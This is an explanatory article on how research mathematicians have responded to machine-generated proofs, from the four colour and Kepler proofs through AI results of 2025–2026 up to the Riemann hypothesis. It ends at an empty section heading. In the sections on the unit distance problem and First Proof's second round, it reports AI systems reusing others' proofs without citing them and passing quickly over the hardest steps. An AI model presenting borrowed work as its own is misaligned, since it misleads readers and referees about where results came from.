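# How research mathematicians are responding to machine-generated proofs

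## What is a proof for, and how did mathematicians take earlier computer proofs?

A machine-generated proof is one that an AI system finds and writes out, with or without help from people. Until recently such proofs covered only minor lemmas. In 2026 AI systems settled some of the best-known questions in mathematics, including whether solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. Research mathematicians then began to argue in public about whether a correct proof that nobody follows is worth much, who deserves credit for it, and what students should now learn. Much of this argument goes back to two computer-assisted proofs of the late twentieth century and a dispute in the 1990s over what mathematicians produce.

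### Some terms

An open problem is a precise question that nobody has yet answered. A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but have not proved, and a theorem is a statement that somebody has proved.

Nearly all the proofs in mathematics journals are informal proofs, arguments in ordinary mathematical prose whose readers fill in the routine steps. Schleicher (2024) gives the working definition as "a sequence of arguments that convinces an educated reader". A formal proof spells out every step in a precise logical language, down to the axioms, so that a program can check it. Formalization means translating an informal proof into a formal one, which people (and now AI systems) do in software called a proof assistant. A small core program in the proof assistant, the kernel, checks the result. Rocq (formerly Coq), HOL Light, Isabelle and Lean are proof assistants. Lean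 matters most for the events of 2026, together with Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that Lean's users maintain so that nobody has to start from the axioms.

The AI systems are mostly language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, uses a geometry textbook to illustrate how prediction can require following the mathematics. To guess the next symbol in a proof with near certainty, a reader has to follow the geometry. Further training enables these models to write working code and, some of the time, correct mathematics.

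Before a journal publishes a paper, its editor sends it to referees, unpaid experts who report on whether it is correct and worth publishing. Priority, the recognition for getting a result first, now depends on publication, but it did not always. In *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, Gamburd (2026) recalls that Tartaglia gave Cardano the solution of the cubic equation only under oath, and that Newton sent Leibniz his calculus as an anagram. Academies and journals changed this by giving priority to whoever published first. A published paper then announced a result, named the people behind it and showed that they understood it. Gamburd argues that nobody had to separate these functions while the only way to produce a deep theorem was to understand it.

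### The jobs of a proof

A proof shows that a statement is true. It may also explain why, and may supply a method that works on other problems. A proof can do one of these things well and another badly.

For example, the first n odd numbers add up to n²: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and so on. One can prove this with algebra, by noting that n² plus the next odd number, 2n + 1, equals (n + 1)². Or one can draw a square of dots, n on each side. Enlarging it by one row and one column takes 2n + 1 dots, which is the next odd number. Both arguments are correct, but most people feel that only the second explains why the result is true. It also suggests what to try next, such as building up a cube in layers.

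In 1999 the philosopher Yehuda Rav used a thought experiment, retold in Enayat's *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* (2026), to argue that proofs do more than certify theorems. He imagined a computer called PYTHIAGORA that answers "true" or "false" to any well-posed mathematical question. If certification were the whole purpose of proof, mathematicians could stop proving things and spend their time on conjectures. Rav thought this would be a serious loss, because the methods, constructions and links between fields are in the proofs, not the theorems. In support, Enayat points out that mathematicians keep looking for new proofs of theorems they already know to be true. He also notes that the thought experiment fits current AI systems less well, because they supply the proof as well as the answer. People can learn whatever methods the proof contains, provided that somebody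 can extract them.

Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) go further in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, arguing that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have value for knowledge. The history of the four colour theorem contains a good example of a proof that had such value without being formally correct.

### The four colour theorem

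The four-colour theorem is the claim that four colours are enough to colour any map in the plane so that countries sharing a stretch of border differ. Touching at a point does not count, and each country must be in one piece. Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, traces the question to 1852, when Francis Guthrie was colouring the counties of England. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, but it was wrong, and according to *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021), nobody noticed for eleven years. Although it failed to certify the theorem, Kempe's argument was a very good source of method, and the first correct proof used some of his ideas.

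That correct proof came in 1976 from Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken at the University of Illinois. Suppose that some map needs five colours, and take the smallest such map. Appel and Haken drew up a list of small arrangements of countries and showed that this map must contain at least one of them. They also showed that every arrangement on the list is "reducible", meaning that any map containing it can be coloured with four colours if all smaller maps can. This contradiction means that no map needs five colours. Aberdein, in *The Uses of Argument in Mathematics*, notes that a person could verify the first step by hand, although a computer search had found the list. Checking reducibility required a computer. Accounts usually put the number of arrangements at 1,834 (Aberdein gives 1,482), and checking them took over a month of continuous computing, according to *Apriori Knowledge in an Era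 of Computational Opacity* (2024).

Mathematicians disagreed about the proof. *Proofs Versus Experiments* describes critics who disliked its lack of structure or could not accept calculations that no person could verify, and graph theorists who replied that other proofs in their field were about as complicated. In 1991, Paul Erdős still would have preferred a proof without a computer, but he accepted this one because "beggars cannot be choosers", as quoted in *Coloring graphs using topology* (2014). Speaking in Helsinki two years after the proof, Haken distinguished a proof, which is a sequence of elementary logical steps, from a demonstration, which a human being reads. In a line that Gamburd quotes, he said the computer could print the proof "perhaps on 30,000 pages; but who wanted to see it?"

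In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko raised an objection to the computer proof of the four-color theorem. On the traditional view, a proof gives certain knowledge without any appeal to observation, and a mathematician can survey it, which means go through it and take it in. No mathematician could survey the whole of this proof, so belief in the theorem needed an extra premise, that carefully written programs reliably give true outputs. Tymoczko considered this a claim about a piece of scientific equipment, and concluded that mathematics had become partly an empirical science. The philosopher Tyler Burge disagreed, arguing that the program's output could justify belief in the same non-empirical way as an ordinary proof.

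Later work has addressed part of Tymoczko's worry. In a 1989 book, Appel and Haken corrected some fairly minor errors in their proof. Between 1997 and 2005, according to Robin Whitty's website Theorem of the Day, other mathematicians simplified the proof and Georges Gonthier formalized it in Coq. Doubting the theorem now means doubting a proof assistant that many people have tested on many other theorems, which is much harder than doubting a special-purpose program from the 1970s. But accepting the proof still requires trusting a machine, and formalization did not make the cases surveyable. In 1998, after helping to simplify the proof, Thomas wrote in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* that the result was "not yet fully understood".

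### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler asserted that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the greengrocer's pyramid, which fills π/√18 of it, or about 74%. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998. Their proof first divides space so that the problem reduces to a single ball and its near neighbours. Any counterexample would then produce a network of points and lines with many special properties. One program lists all such networks, and others show for each one that no real arrangement of balls could produce it. The proof also relies on about a thousand inequalities that only a computer can practically verify.

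*Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees to the proof of the Kepler conjecture. Hales recalls that the review went on for years until they "became exhausted and quit" (*The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, 2024). According to a later summary by Cambridge University Press, they had checked many parts and found no errors, but did not have the time or energy to verify everything. The full proof appeared nearly eight years after submission, without complete certification. The editors also adopted a policy for computer-assisted proofs, under which referees might not check the computer part line by line and would instead examine how the authors had guarded against error.

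This problem was different from the one with the four colour theorem. No one was willing to continue refereeing the proof, which even mathematicians with no philosophical objection to computers could see was a problem.

In January 2003 Hales announced Flyspeck, a project to produce a formal proof and so bypass the referees. The team declared it complete on 10 August 2014. By Hales's estimate, it took 20 years of labour and came to about half a million lines of code. The kernel of HOL Light, the proof assistant that did most of the checking, is only a few hundred lines long. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) reports that the work corrected hundreds of small errors. The most significant error in the original proof was in its most technical estimate, and it could also be repaired.

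The certificate has limits, which the team acknowledges. Hales and colleagues formalized a rewritten proof, so they do not claim that the 1998 version is free of mistakes. One part was done in a second proof assistant, Isabelle, and the HOL Light proof assumes a hand-translated version of that part's conclusion. Hales calls this "the weakest link in the entire Flyspeck project".

It is less clear whether Flyspeck made the theorem easier to understand. Hales reorganized the argument into largely independent parts and wrote a book about it. But he and Ferguson had originally used computers as a last resort, and the new version used them freely. A better way of cutting up space shortened the text but added cases and lengthened the calculations, so the version that was easiest to certify was not always the easiest to read. Still, people had devised the strategy and could explain it to each other.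 Gamburd makes the same observation about the four colour proof, and regards the loss of that human understanding, rather than the arrival of the computer, as the turning point.

### What mathematicians are trying to produce

Between these two episodes, mathematicians had a dispute about standards that had little to do with computers. In *Theoretical mathematics* (1993), Jaffe and Quinn worried about too little proof as many ideas from physics entered geometry and topology, often as bold claims with only sketches of arguments. They proposed calling such speculative work "theoretical mathematics", by analogy with theoretical physics. They compared rigorous proof to experiment because it makes claims reliable and often produces new insights.

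Jaffe and Quinn welcomed speculation but wanted it clearly labelled. Mathematicians can build on the published literature because it is nearly always sound, and even a few serious errors would force everyone to spend far more time checking. Jaffe and Quinn were also concerned about credit. If someone claims a theorem on the strength of a sketch, whoever later does the hard work is seen as only "filling in the details" and gets much less credit than for proving a conjecture, so nobody does the work and the area dies. They wanted authors to call unproved claims conjectures and to reserve a major share of the credit for the eventual proof.

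One of their cautionary examples was William Thurston, who had announced a theorem about the shapes of a large class of three-dimensional spaces. They wrote that for many researchers his claim, never fully proved in print, had become "a roadblock rather than an inspiration". Thurston replied in 1994 with *On proof and progress in mathematics*. He began by asking how mathematicians "advance human understanding of mathematics", rather than how they prove theorems, and held that they succeed when their work enables people to think more clearly and effectively about the subject. He compared counting theorems to a beginner printing out the first 10,000 primes and then finding that a list was not what he wanted.

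He likewise thought the four colour controversy reflected a desire to understand the proof and had little to do with doubts about its correctness. That fits Erdős and Haken fairly well, but not Tymoczko, whose objection was about the grounds for believing the theorem.

Thurston's best evidence came from his own career. As a young man he proved a series of dramatic theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, and wrote them up in a dense style. Within a couple of years people were leaving the field. Colleagues advised students to stay away because Thurston was "cleaning it out", although he thought plenty of good questions remained. He took a different approach to three-dimensional spaces: he sent notes on his ways of thinking to about 1,200 people, was slow to publish all the theorems he could prove, and left room for others to earn credit. That field flourished. His experience suggests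 that a rapid supply of correct theorems can drive people out of a subject, even when a human proves them, though these are one man's recollections and the two fields may have differed in other ways.

He wanted mathematicians to make their proofs clearer, not looser, so that weaknesses would be easy to detect. He claimed that reliability comes mainly from people thinking critically about ideas, and that a community's knowledge is more in its members' minds than in its documents. He called formal proofs "mostly irrelevant" for the present, but expected software for writing them to become part of the ordinary working environment before long.

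Jaffe and Quinn were not persuaded. They answered in *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”* that Thurston was an extraordinarily powerful mathematician who could learn through conversation. Most mathematicians cannot, they argued, particularly those far from the main centres or working decades later, and they depend on what is in print. Thurston had pointed to Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which experts believed because of its main ideas before anyone could check the details. Jaffe and Quinn noted that those details were still inconclusive in December 1993. The proof did have a gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor closed the following year. The case supports both sides, because the experts were right about the approach but the proof they believed was incomplete. Both sides valued proofs for more than certification, but they disagreed about whether mathematical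 knowledge sits mainly in documents or in people.

Thurston's essay has become the standard text on the subject, and Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls its formulation as relevant now as it was in 1994. But Hanna and Larvor, in *As Thurston Says*, warn against treating it as a description of how all mathematicians work, because equally distinguished mathematicians who rely on computers describe mathematical work very differently. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) adds that readers often forget that Thurston was defending his own work in the essay.

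In 2022 Akshay Venkatesh, a number theorist and Fields medallist, considered a machine that produces hard proofs easily, which neither side had to do in 1994. His essay was published in 2024 as *Some Thoughts on Automation and Mathematical Research*. According to Enayat's summary, it is about how automation may alter the processes by which mathematicians come to value things and agree about them. Venkatesh imagined a machine called Alephzero that has taught itself the graduate textbooks overnight. As Gamburd recounts it, he set aside whether such a machine could reach mathematics beyond human comprehension, because he cared only about its effect on people. He suggested that machines and concepts "compete for a similar function". He seems to mean that mathematicians invent concepts partly to get through arguments that would otherwise be too long for them, and may value those concepts less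 once a machine can handle the long arguments. He thought this might force mathematicians to rewrite their language so completely that those of today and those of the near future would barely understand each other.

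## What have AI systems proved, and how did expert opinion move?

In 2021, every AI system struggled with simple word problems from primary school, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). When Venkatesh imagined Alephzero in 2022, no machine came close to it. By the end of November 2026, AI systems had settled the Riemann hypothesis and several other famous problems. Mathematicians commented on nearly every step, often making forecasts that can now be compared with what happened.

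### The Olympiad of 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for school pupils, who have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that experimental models had each solved five of the six. Both models scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. OpenAI's model worked without the internet or mathematical software, and three former medallists graded its proofs. According to Scientific American, 26 of the 630 contestants did better. On the Lean community's forum (2025), one user called the result a "super impressive achievement".

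Emily Riehl, a mathematician at Johns Hopkins University who works on formalization, was less impressed. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, she pointed out that a model can write many solutions and submit the best one, as if several students worked separately and handed in only their best paper. Publicly available models produced no completely correct solutions in a parallel test. The Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, said his organization "cannot validate the methods", including how much computing the companies used and whether people had helped.

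Riehl mainly argued that contest problems differ from research, where a problem can take nine years rather than nine hours. She quoted Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who said that he arrived at Cambridge with an Olympiad gold medal but was "in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there". Every model she had asked about her own specialty had made the same subtle mistake. She was happy to let AI try her problems, but only if a proof assistant could check the answers, and she thought the technology was not quite ready. The start-up Harmonic had posted formal proofs for five of the Olympiad problems, but such models needed specially written questions and days of computing.

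### Lost solutions and ten unpublished lemmas

Paul Erdős left behind many open problems. A website run by Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists 1,179 of them, from minor curiosities to central questions. In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, then at Columbia University, noticed that number 339 looked too easy to be open. He asked ChatGPT, which gave him a reference to a published solution. He and Mark Sellke, who was on leave at OpenAI, then found forgotten solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another eleven. That month OpenAI had to retract a claim that a model had solved ten open Erdős problems, because several of the solutions were already known.

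By February 2026, AI tools had helped reclassify about 100 Erdős problems as solved. Most of this was literature search, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* For example, Google's Gemini found a passing remark in a 1981 paper that solved one of the problems. In at least two cases, however, a model constructed an original proof with little human input. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, complained that parts of the internet had "vastly overhyped" every individual result. Andrew Sutherland of MIT said that most Erdős problems have no wider implications, though he already considered the models useful research assistants. The article concluded that AI was "still nowhere near being able to solve major open problems".

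Contest problems are artificial, and an Erdős problem may have a forgotten solution. Eleven mathematicians therefore set up a test called First Proof. They chose ten lemmas that they had proved but not yet released, each with a proof of at most five pages, and posted the encrypted proofs online. Anyone then had a week to try to prove the lemmas with AI. *First Proof* (2026) makes clear that this tests only the last and best-specified stage of research, after someone has found the question and the framework for it. The precautions failed once, because Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist on the team, had overlooked a partial proof of his lemma in an archived copy of his website.

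OpenAI's model appeared to prove five of the ten lemmas. Google's system, Aletheia, seemed to prove six, although experts disagreed about one. Together they solved as many as eight at least partially, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. The best public models had solved two in the team's own tests, and outside groups that combined several models added one more. Nobody could say how much of this gap came from better models and how much from human help. Google said nobody had intervened. The Stack reported that OpenAI's researchers had prompted their model along the way and had not kept clear transcripts.

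Litt had expected worse, but he also complained of "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Models would overstate the published results they cited, or make a crucial mistake in the middle of a tedious calculation, where a reader would easily miss it. In April, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) likened the Olympiad to entering an ambitious college course and First Proof to finishing graduate school. That seems generous for a test of ten lemmas without formal grading, though nine months earlier mathematicians had been arguing about school problems.

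### The unit distance problem

In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro solved another Erdős problem, number 1196, which concerns sets of whole numbers that generalize the primes. People had worked on it for 60 years. Liam Price, an amateur, gave the model, which anyone could pay to use, only the statement of the problem. Erdős and his successors had approached the problem through probability, but the model used a different method, and its proof took less than a page. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that Jared Lichtman of Stanford University called the result a "Book Proof", after Erdős's idea that God keeps a book of the most elegant proofs.

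The unit distance problem was far better known. It is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a sheet of paper. Nine points spaced one unit apart in a row give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid with the same spacing gives twelve. In a large square grid, nearly every point has four neighbours one unit away. Each pair includes two points, so the total is about 2n.

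A finer grid gives more unit-distance pairs. Among points with whole-number coordinates, each point has twelve others at distance 5. Four lie along the axes, and the other eight are diagonal, such as the point 3 across and 4 up, because 3² + 4² = 5². Shrinking the grid until this distance becomes one unit raises the total from about 2n to about 6n. Some larger distances occur in even more directions. In 1946 Erdős showed that choosing such a distance carefully gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. Because C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, the total grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better, meaning that the maximum is n^(1 + o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that tends to zero as n grows.

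On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its unreleased internal models had refuted the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, for some fixed δ > 0. Will Sawin of Princeton University soon showed that δ can be 0.014. The maximum number of pairs is still unknown, because the best upper bound, from 1984, is about n^(4/3).

The proof starts from the fact that the points of Erdős's grid can be treated as Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The many directions at a given distance come from the ways these numbers factorize. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with more complicated number systems that have richer symmetries. Their elements form a grid in a higher-dimensional space, and flattening part of that grid onto the plane gives points with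 many more unit distances. To show that suitable number systems exist, the proof uses tools that algebraic number theorists already knew but nobody had expected to matter for distances in the plane.

Five weeks before the announcement, Bloom had listed the unit distance problem among his top ten Erdős problems. According to vzocca's *A Discovery by Accident?*, he did so partly to correct the impression that every Erdős problem was a trivial puzzle that nobody had tried. OpenAI asked outside mathematicians to check the proof, and nine of them published a simplified and somewhat more general version with their own comments, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

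Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote that "no previous AI-generated proof has come close" to deserving a place in a top journal, as Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports. The number theorist Arul Shankar thought OpenAI's proof showed that models can have original ideas and carry them through. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) quotes Litt, who had dismissed the earlier Erdős results, as calling this one exciting "in itself". Jacob Tsimerman, also at Toronto, thought AI had an advantage because it can explore difficult territory for longer than people can without getting overwhelmed.

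The mathematicians who studied the AI's counterexample also had reservations. Most experts had believed Erdős's conjecture and put their effort into proving it. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard University thought the group would have found a counterexample if it had spent as long looking for one as it spent studying the AI's. Several members of the group noted that a proof would probably have required new insights with wider uses, whereas the counterexample applied existing tools in a new setting. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, agreed that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new. Wood added that the model had not credited very similar ideas in the literature, which would be "professional malpractice" for a person who knew of them.

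Litt thought the model had been lucky to find a case where experts had missed a fairly simple approach, but he said of such cases, "my guess is we're about to find out they're actually not that rare."

### Referees grade four systems

First Proof ran its second round under much stricter rules. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten new problems, each with an unpublished human proof of at most eight pages. The organizers ran every system themselves, with no human help and a limit of 24 hours, and accepted only systems built on publicly available models. One entry was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, prompted once per problem. The other three were harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times and combine or check its answers. They came from teams at ETH Zurich and Aarhus, at UCLA, and at Princeton.

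The four systems produced 39 solutions, and 30 expert referees graded them without knowing which system had written each one. At least two referees read each solution. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Referees considered an error minor if they would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without anyone reviewing the correction.

Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) cautions that this total combines the successes of four systems, so no single system scored 70%. Also, "minor revisions" does not mean that a solution was ready to publish.

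One system solved a problem about random processes that had taken its three contributors four to five weeks. The system's approach differed from the human proof and impressed the referees. But no system made substantial progress on a geometry problem that Larry Guth of MIT had solved as a young researcher in about two weeks of part-time work. How long a problem takes a person is evidently a poor guide to whether a model can solve it.

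The systems did best when the literature contained a similar result. Richard Schwartz of Brown University posed a variant of his own theorem about paper Möbius bands, and three systems solved it by adapting his earlier proof. Two of them followed his paper down to the labels in his diagrams but did not cite it. One solution cited older papers, and a referee, evidently Schwartz, wrote that "it is pretty shocking that mine is not" cited. Referees found missing or incorrect citations in more than half of the 39 solutions. They also saw many proofs that explained routine steps in great detail but passed quickly over the hardest one.

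The academic teams showed that a harness could produce better mathematics than its underlying model, but at a high price. The UCLA harness cost $4,799 for all ten problems, compared with $117 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro.

### From the July congress to Navier–Stokes

Tsimerman received a Fields Medal at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia in July 2026. He ended his lecture there by predicting that within a few years AI would become superhuman at mathematics, including making conjectures and insightful definitions as well as proofs. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *新晋菲尔兹奖得主，当天宣布加入OpenAI* (2026), reports that he had earlier suggested two years rather than five, and quotes him as saying that he did not expect the profession to continue in its present form. He announced at the congress that he was joining OpenAI to work on AI safety, and Spektrum's *Zukunft der Mathematik* describes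 harsh criticism of the move.

Sergiu Klainerman, a mathematician known for his work on the stability of black holes, called the prediction irresponsible. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026), he objected to its certainty and its demoralizing effect on young mathematicians. In a lecture at the same congress, Tao assumed that systems able to do research-level mathematics would arrive, without arguing about when, and asked what mathematicians want from research.

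There was already some evidence for Tsimerman's view. Days before the congress, a former student of his who worked at the AI company Anthropic had used its model Claude Fable 5 to refute the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years. Roughly, the conjecture was that if a transformation of space given by polynomials stretches volumes by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another such transformation can undo it.

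At the start of August OpenAI published solutions to ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. The solutions came from an internal version of its next model, Astra. The company said each one cost under $2,000. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that it had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on and failed to solve. Litt said "It's a big deal," as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Astra's lead over public models may have been small. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports a claim by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, that the public Claude Fable had reproduced about half the results within 24 hours, from a generic prompt and without internet access.

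On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem is whether a three-dimensional fluid flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth under the Navier–Stokes equations, or can break down after a finite time, for example because the velocity grows without limit at some point. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. OpenAI reportedly used up to 10,000 copies of its AI working together, and many millions of dollars' worth of computing. A dispute over credit followed. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) noted that Anthropic and Google were also reporting advances in mathematics.

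### The October release

On 6 October, after taking advice from an independent group of mathematicians, OpenAI released hundreds of results at once. News reports gave different totals because they counted different things. The company's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, gives no total but links to a repository of the papers. Leech and colleagues report that the repository contains 722 papers on 372 problems. Palazzolo, in *How OpenAI Beat Math*, used the number of papers. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) reported more than 350 findings, which fits the number of problems. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) gave a figure of about 4,000, which is the number of problems the model attempted.

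| The October release, as of 10 October 2026 | |
|---|---|
| Problems posed to the model | about 4,000 |
| Problems with a result | 372 |
| Share of the 372 fully solved, by OpenAI's account | 63% |
| Share solved only in special cases | 27% |
| Papers | 722 |
| Share with a complete formal proof in Lean | 42% |
| Proofs withdrawn | 3 |
| Proofs repaired | 14 |
| Average computing per result | about three hours of ChatGPT Pro |

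These figures imply that the model produced a publishable result on about 9% of the problems and fully solved about 6%. Leech and colleagues point out that this is well below the 45% OpenAI had announced earlier. But the list consisted of major open problems, and a mathematician would normally be proud to solve even one. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so most did not follow the pattern of the unit distance problem.

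The results were also cheap. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that three hours of ChatGPT Pro cost between $100 and $1,000. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results each took one prompt to one AI agent. In September, OpenAI had needed thousands of agents for a single problem.

OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results, and it did not release the model. The average cost is a poor guide to the cost of the most celebrated result, which did not come from the standard procedure. Some of the papers depend on each other. A 62-page paper on whether any algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, if it has a solution in fractions relies on two other new results from the same release that nobody had yet confirmed. Four days after the release, nobody had checked that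 the formal statements in Lean matched the original problems.

First Proof published its third round eight days later. This time each problem was scored from −1 to 1, so a system could lose points for a wrong proof, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as correct. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the results for five systems. ProofCouncil, the harness from Zurich and Aarhus, solved nine of the ten problems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven, and MerLean solved four. Siege, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, solved three and abstained on five, while the open-weight system Humanize solved none. *From Solvers to Research* warns against combining these scores with June's because both the problems and the grading had changed. Still, the best result in October came from a single system that any mathematician with enough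 money could have run.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The October result that mathematicians admired most was a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, but irregularly. A good formula estimates how many primes lie below a number x, and the hypothesis amounts to a claim about how far off that estimate can be.

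The link is the zeta function. For a number s greater than 1, its value is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + .... The same value can be written as a product with one factor for each prime, which is why the function contains information about the primes. Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part and can be drawn as points on a plane. He found that the error in the formula for counting primes depends on the points where the function equals zero. Some of these zeros are easy to find and have little effect on the error. All the others lie in a vertical strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, and they are symmetric about the middle line, where the real part is 1/2. The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that they all lie on that line.

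If no zero has a real part above some number θ, the error in the formula's count of primes below x is at most roughly x^θ. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a narrowing sliver at the edges of the strip. OpenAI's model proved, in 199 pages, that no zero has a real part above 7/8. There are about 1.8 × 10^22 primes below 10^24. For that count, a limit of 7/8 allows an error of around 10^21, or several per cent of the total. The full Riemann hypothesis allows an error of only around 10^12, so the formula gets roughly the first ten digits right.

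Leech and colleagues report that the number theorist Frank Calegari described the 7/8 theorem as a result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH [the Riemann hypothesis]". Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, told the New York Times that it would earn a human "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked". Opinions of its originality were less favorable. The paper describes its contribution as a way to make two existing methods compatible.

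The full proof came six weeks later, on 20 November, when Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis "working with Claude", along with a broader version that covers a family of similar functions. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, recalls that someone at dinner the night before had asked him whether an AI proof was still several years away, and that he had advised against being sure of such things. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean rather than an ordinary paper, and within a day independent mathematicians had used several proof checkers to confirm that the steps were valid, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

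On the day of the announcement, the mathematician Kit Yates called the proof "huge news, if true" in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026). A week later, in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026), he expected people to remember it as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken humans in mathematics. Also on 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem than OpenAI's.

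Days later, on 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as Aaronson reported in another post that month, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem compares two quantities computed from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Both add up products that take one entry from each row and column, except that the determinant gives half of these products a minus sign. There are fast ways to compute the determinant, but the theorem shows that the number of additions and multiplications needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in a November post titled *VP ≠ VNP*, called the theorem the year's most important result in his field "for now".

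The next day OpenAI released solutions to two problems in optimization. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026), the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls these the field's two big open problems. The first solution is a fast method for linear programming, the task of finding the best plan under constraints such as a fixed budget. The number of steps it needs does not depend on how many digits the numbers in the problem have. The second disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, the claim that a fairly short path along the edges connects any two corners of a many-dimensional polyhedron.

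### Which doubts held up

The February judgement that AI was nowhere near solving major open problems lasted about three months. Riehl and Buzzard were right in 2025 that an Olympiad medal is weak evidence of research ability, but this didn't help predict how soon the models would improve. Riehl's condition for accepting AI proofs was that a proof assistant could check them. That condition has held up better, since the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came in that form.

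After May, sceptics could still argue that models only found easy approaches that experts had overlooked. That argument is hard to maintain for the Riemann hypothesis, which generations of mathematicians had attacked in every way they could think of. The narrower claim that AI does not create new theories has not been refuted. François Charton of the AI start-up AxiomMath, who is not a sceptic, said in May that theory building was "completely out of reach right now" and would remain so for some time. Bloom knew of nothing interesting that AI had done in category theory, one of the most abstract parts of mathematics.

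Klainerman made this argument most fully after the October release, by comparing Niels Henrik Abel with Évariste Galois. Abel proved that no general formula like the quadratic formula solves equations of the fifth degree. Galois then explained why, by relating each equation to the symmetries of its solutions. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's original proof, but Galois's ideas transformed algebra. Klainerman thinks that AI has so far done work like Abel's, and that nothing yet shows it can do work like Galois's.

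This may be true, but nobody has a good way to test it. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding the right conjectures and definitions at least as important as proving things, but say they have no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI can do it. Mathematicians also took decades to recognize the value of Galois's work. Four months after Tsimerman's lecture, his forecast looked cautious about proofs and was still unresolved about conjectures and definitions.

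Complaints about conduct have lasted longer than doubts about ability. In May, Wood objected that the model had not credited similar work, and in June referees found the same fault in solution after solution. Dolinar could not tell in 2025 how the companies had obtained their Olympiad results, and a year later outsiders still had the prompts for only ten of OpenAI's 372. In October, the company did answer Willison's question about failures by disclosing how many problems the model had attempted.

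## How can a proof written by a machine be checked?

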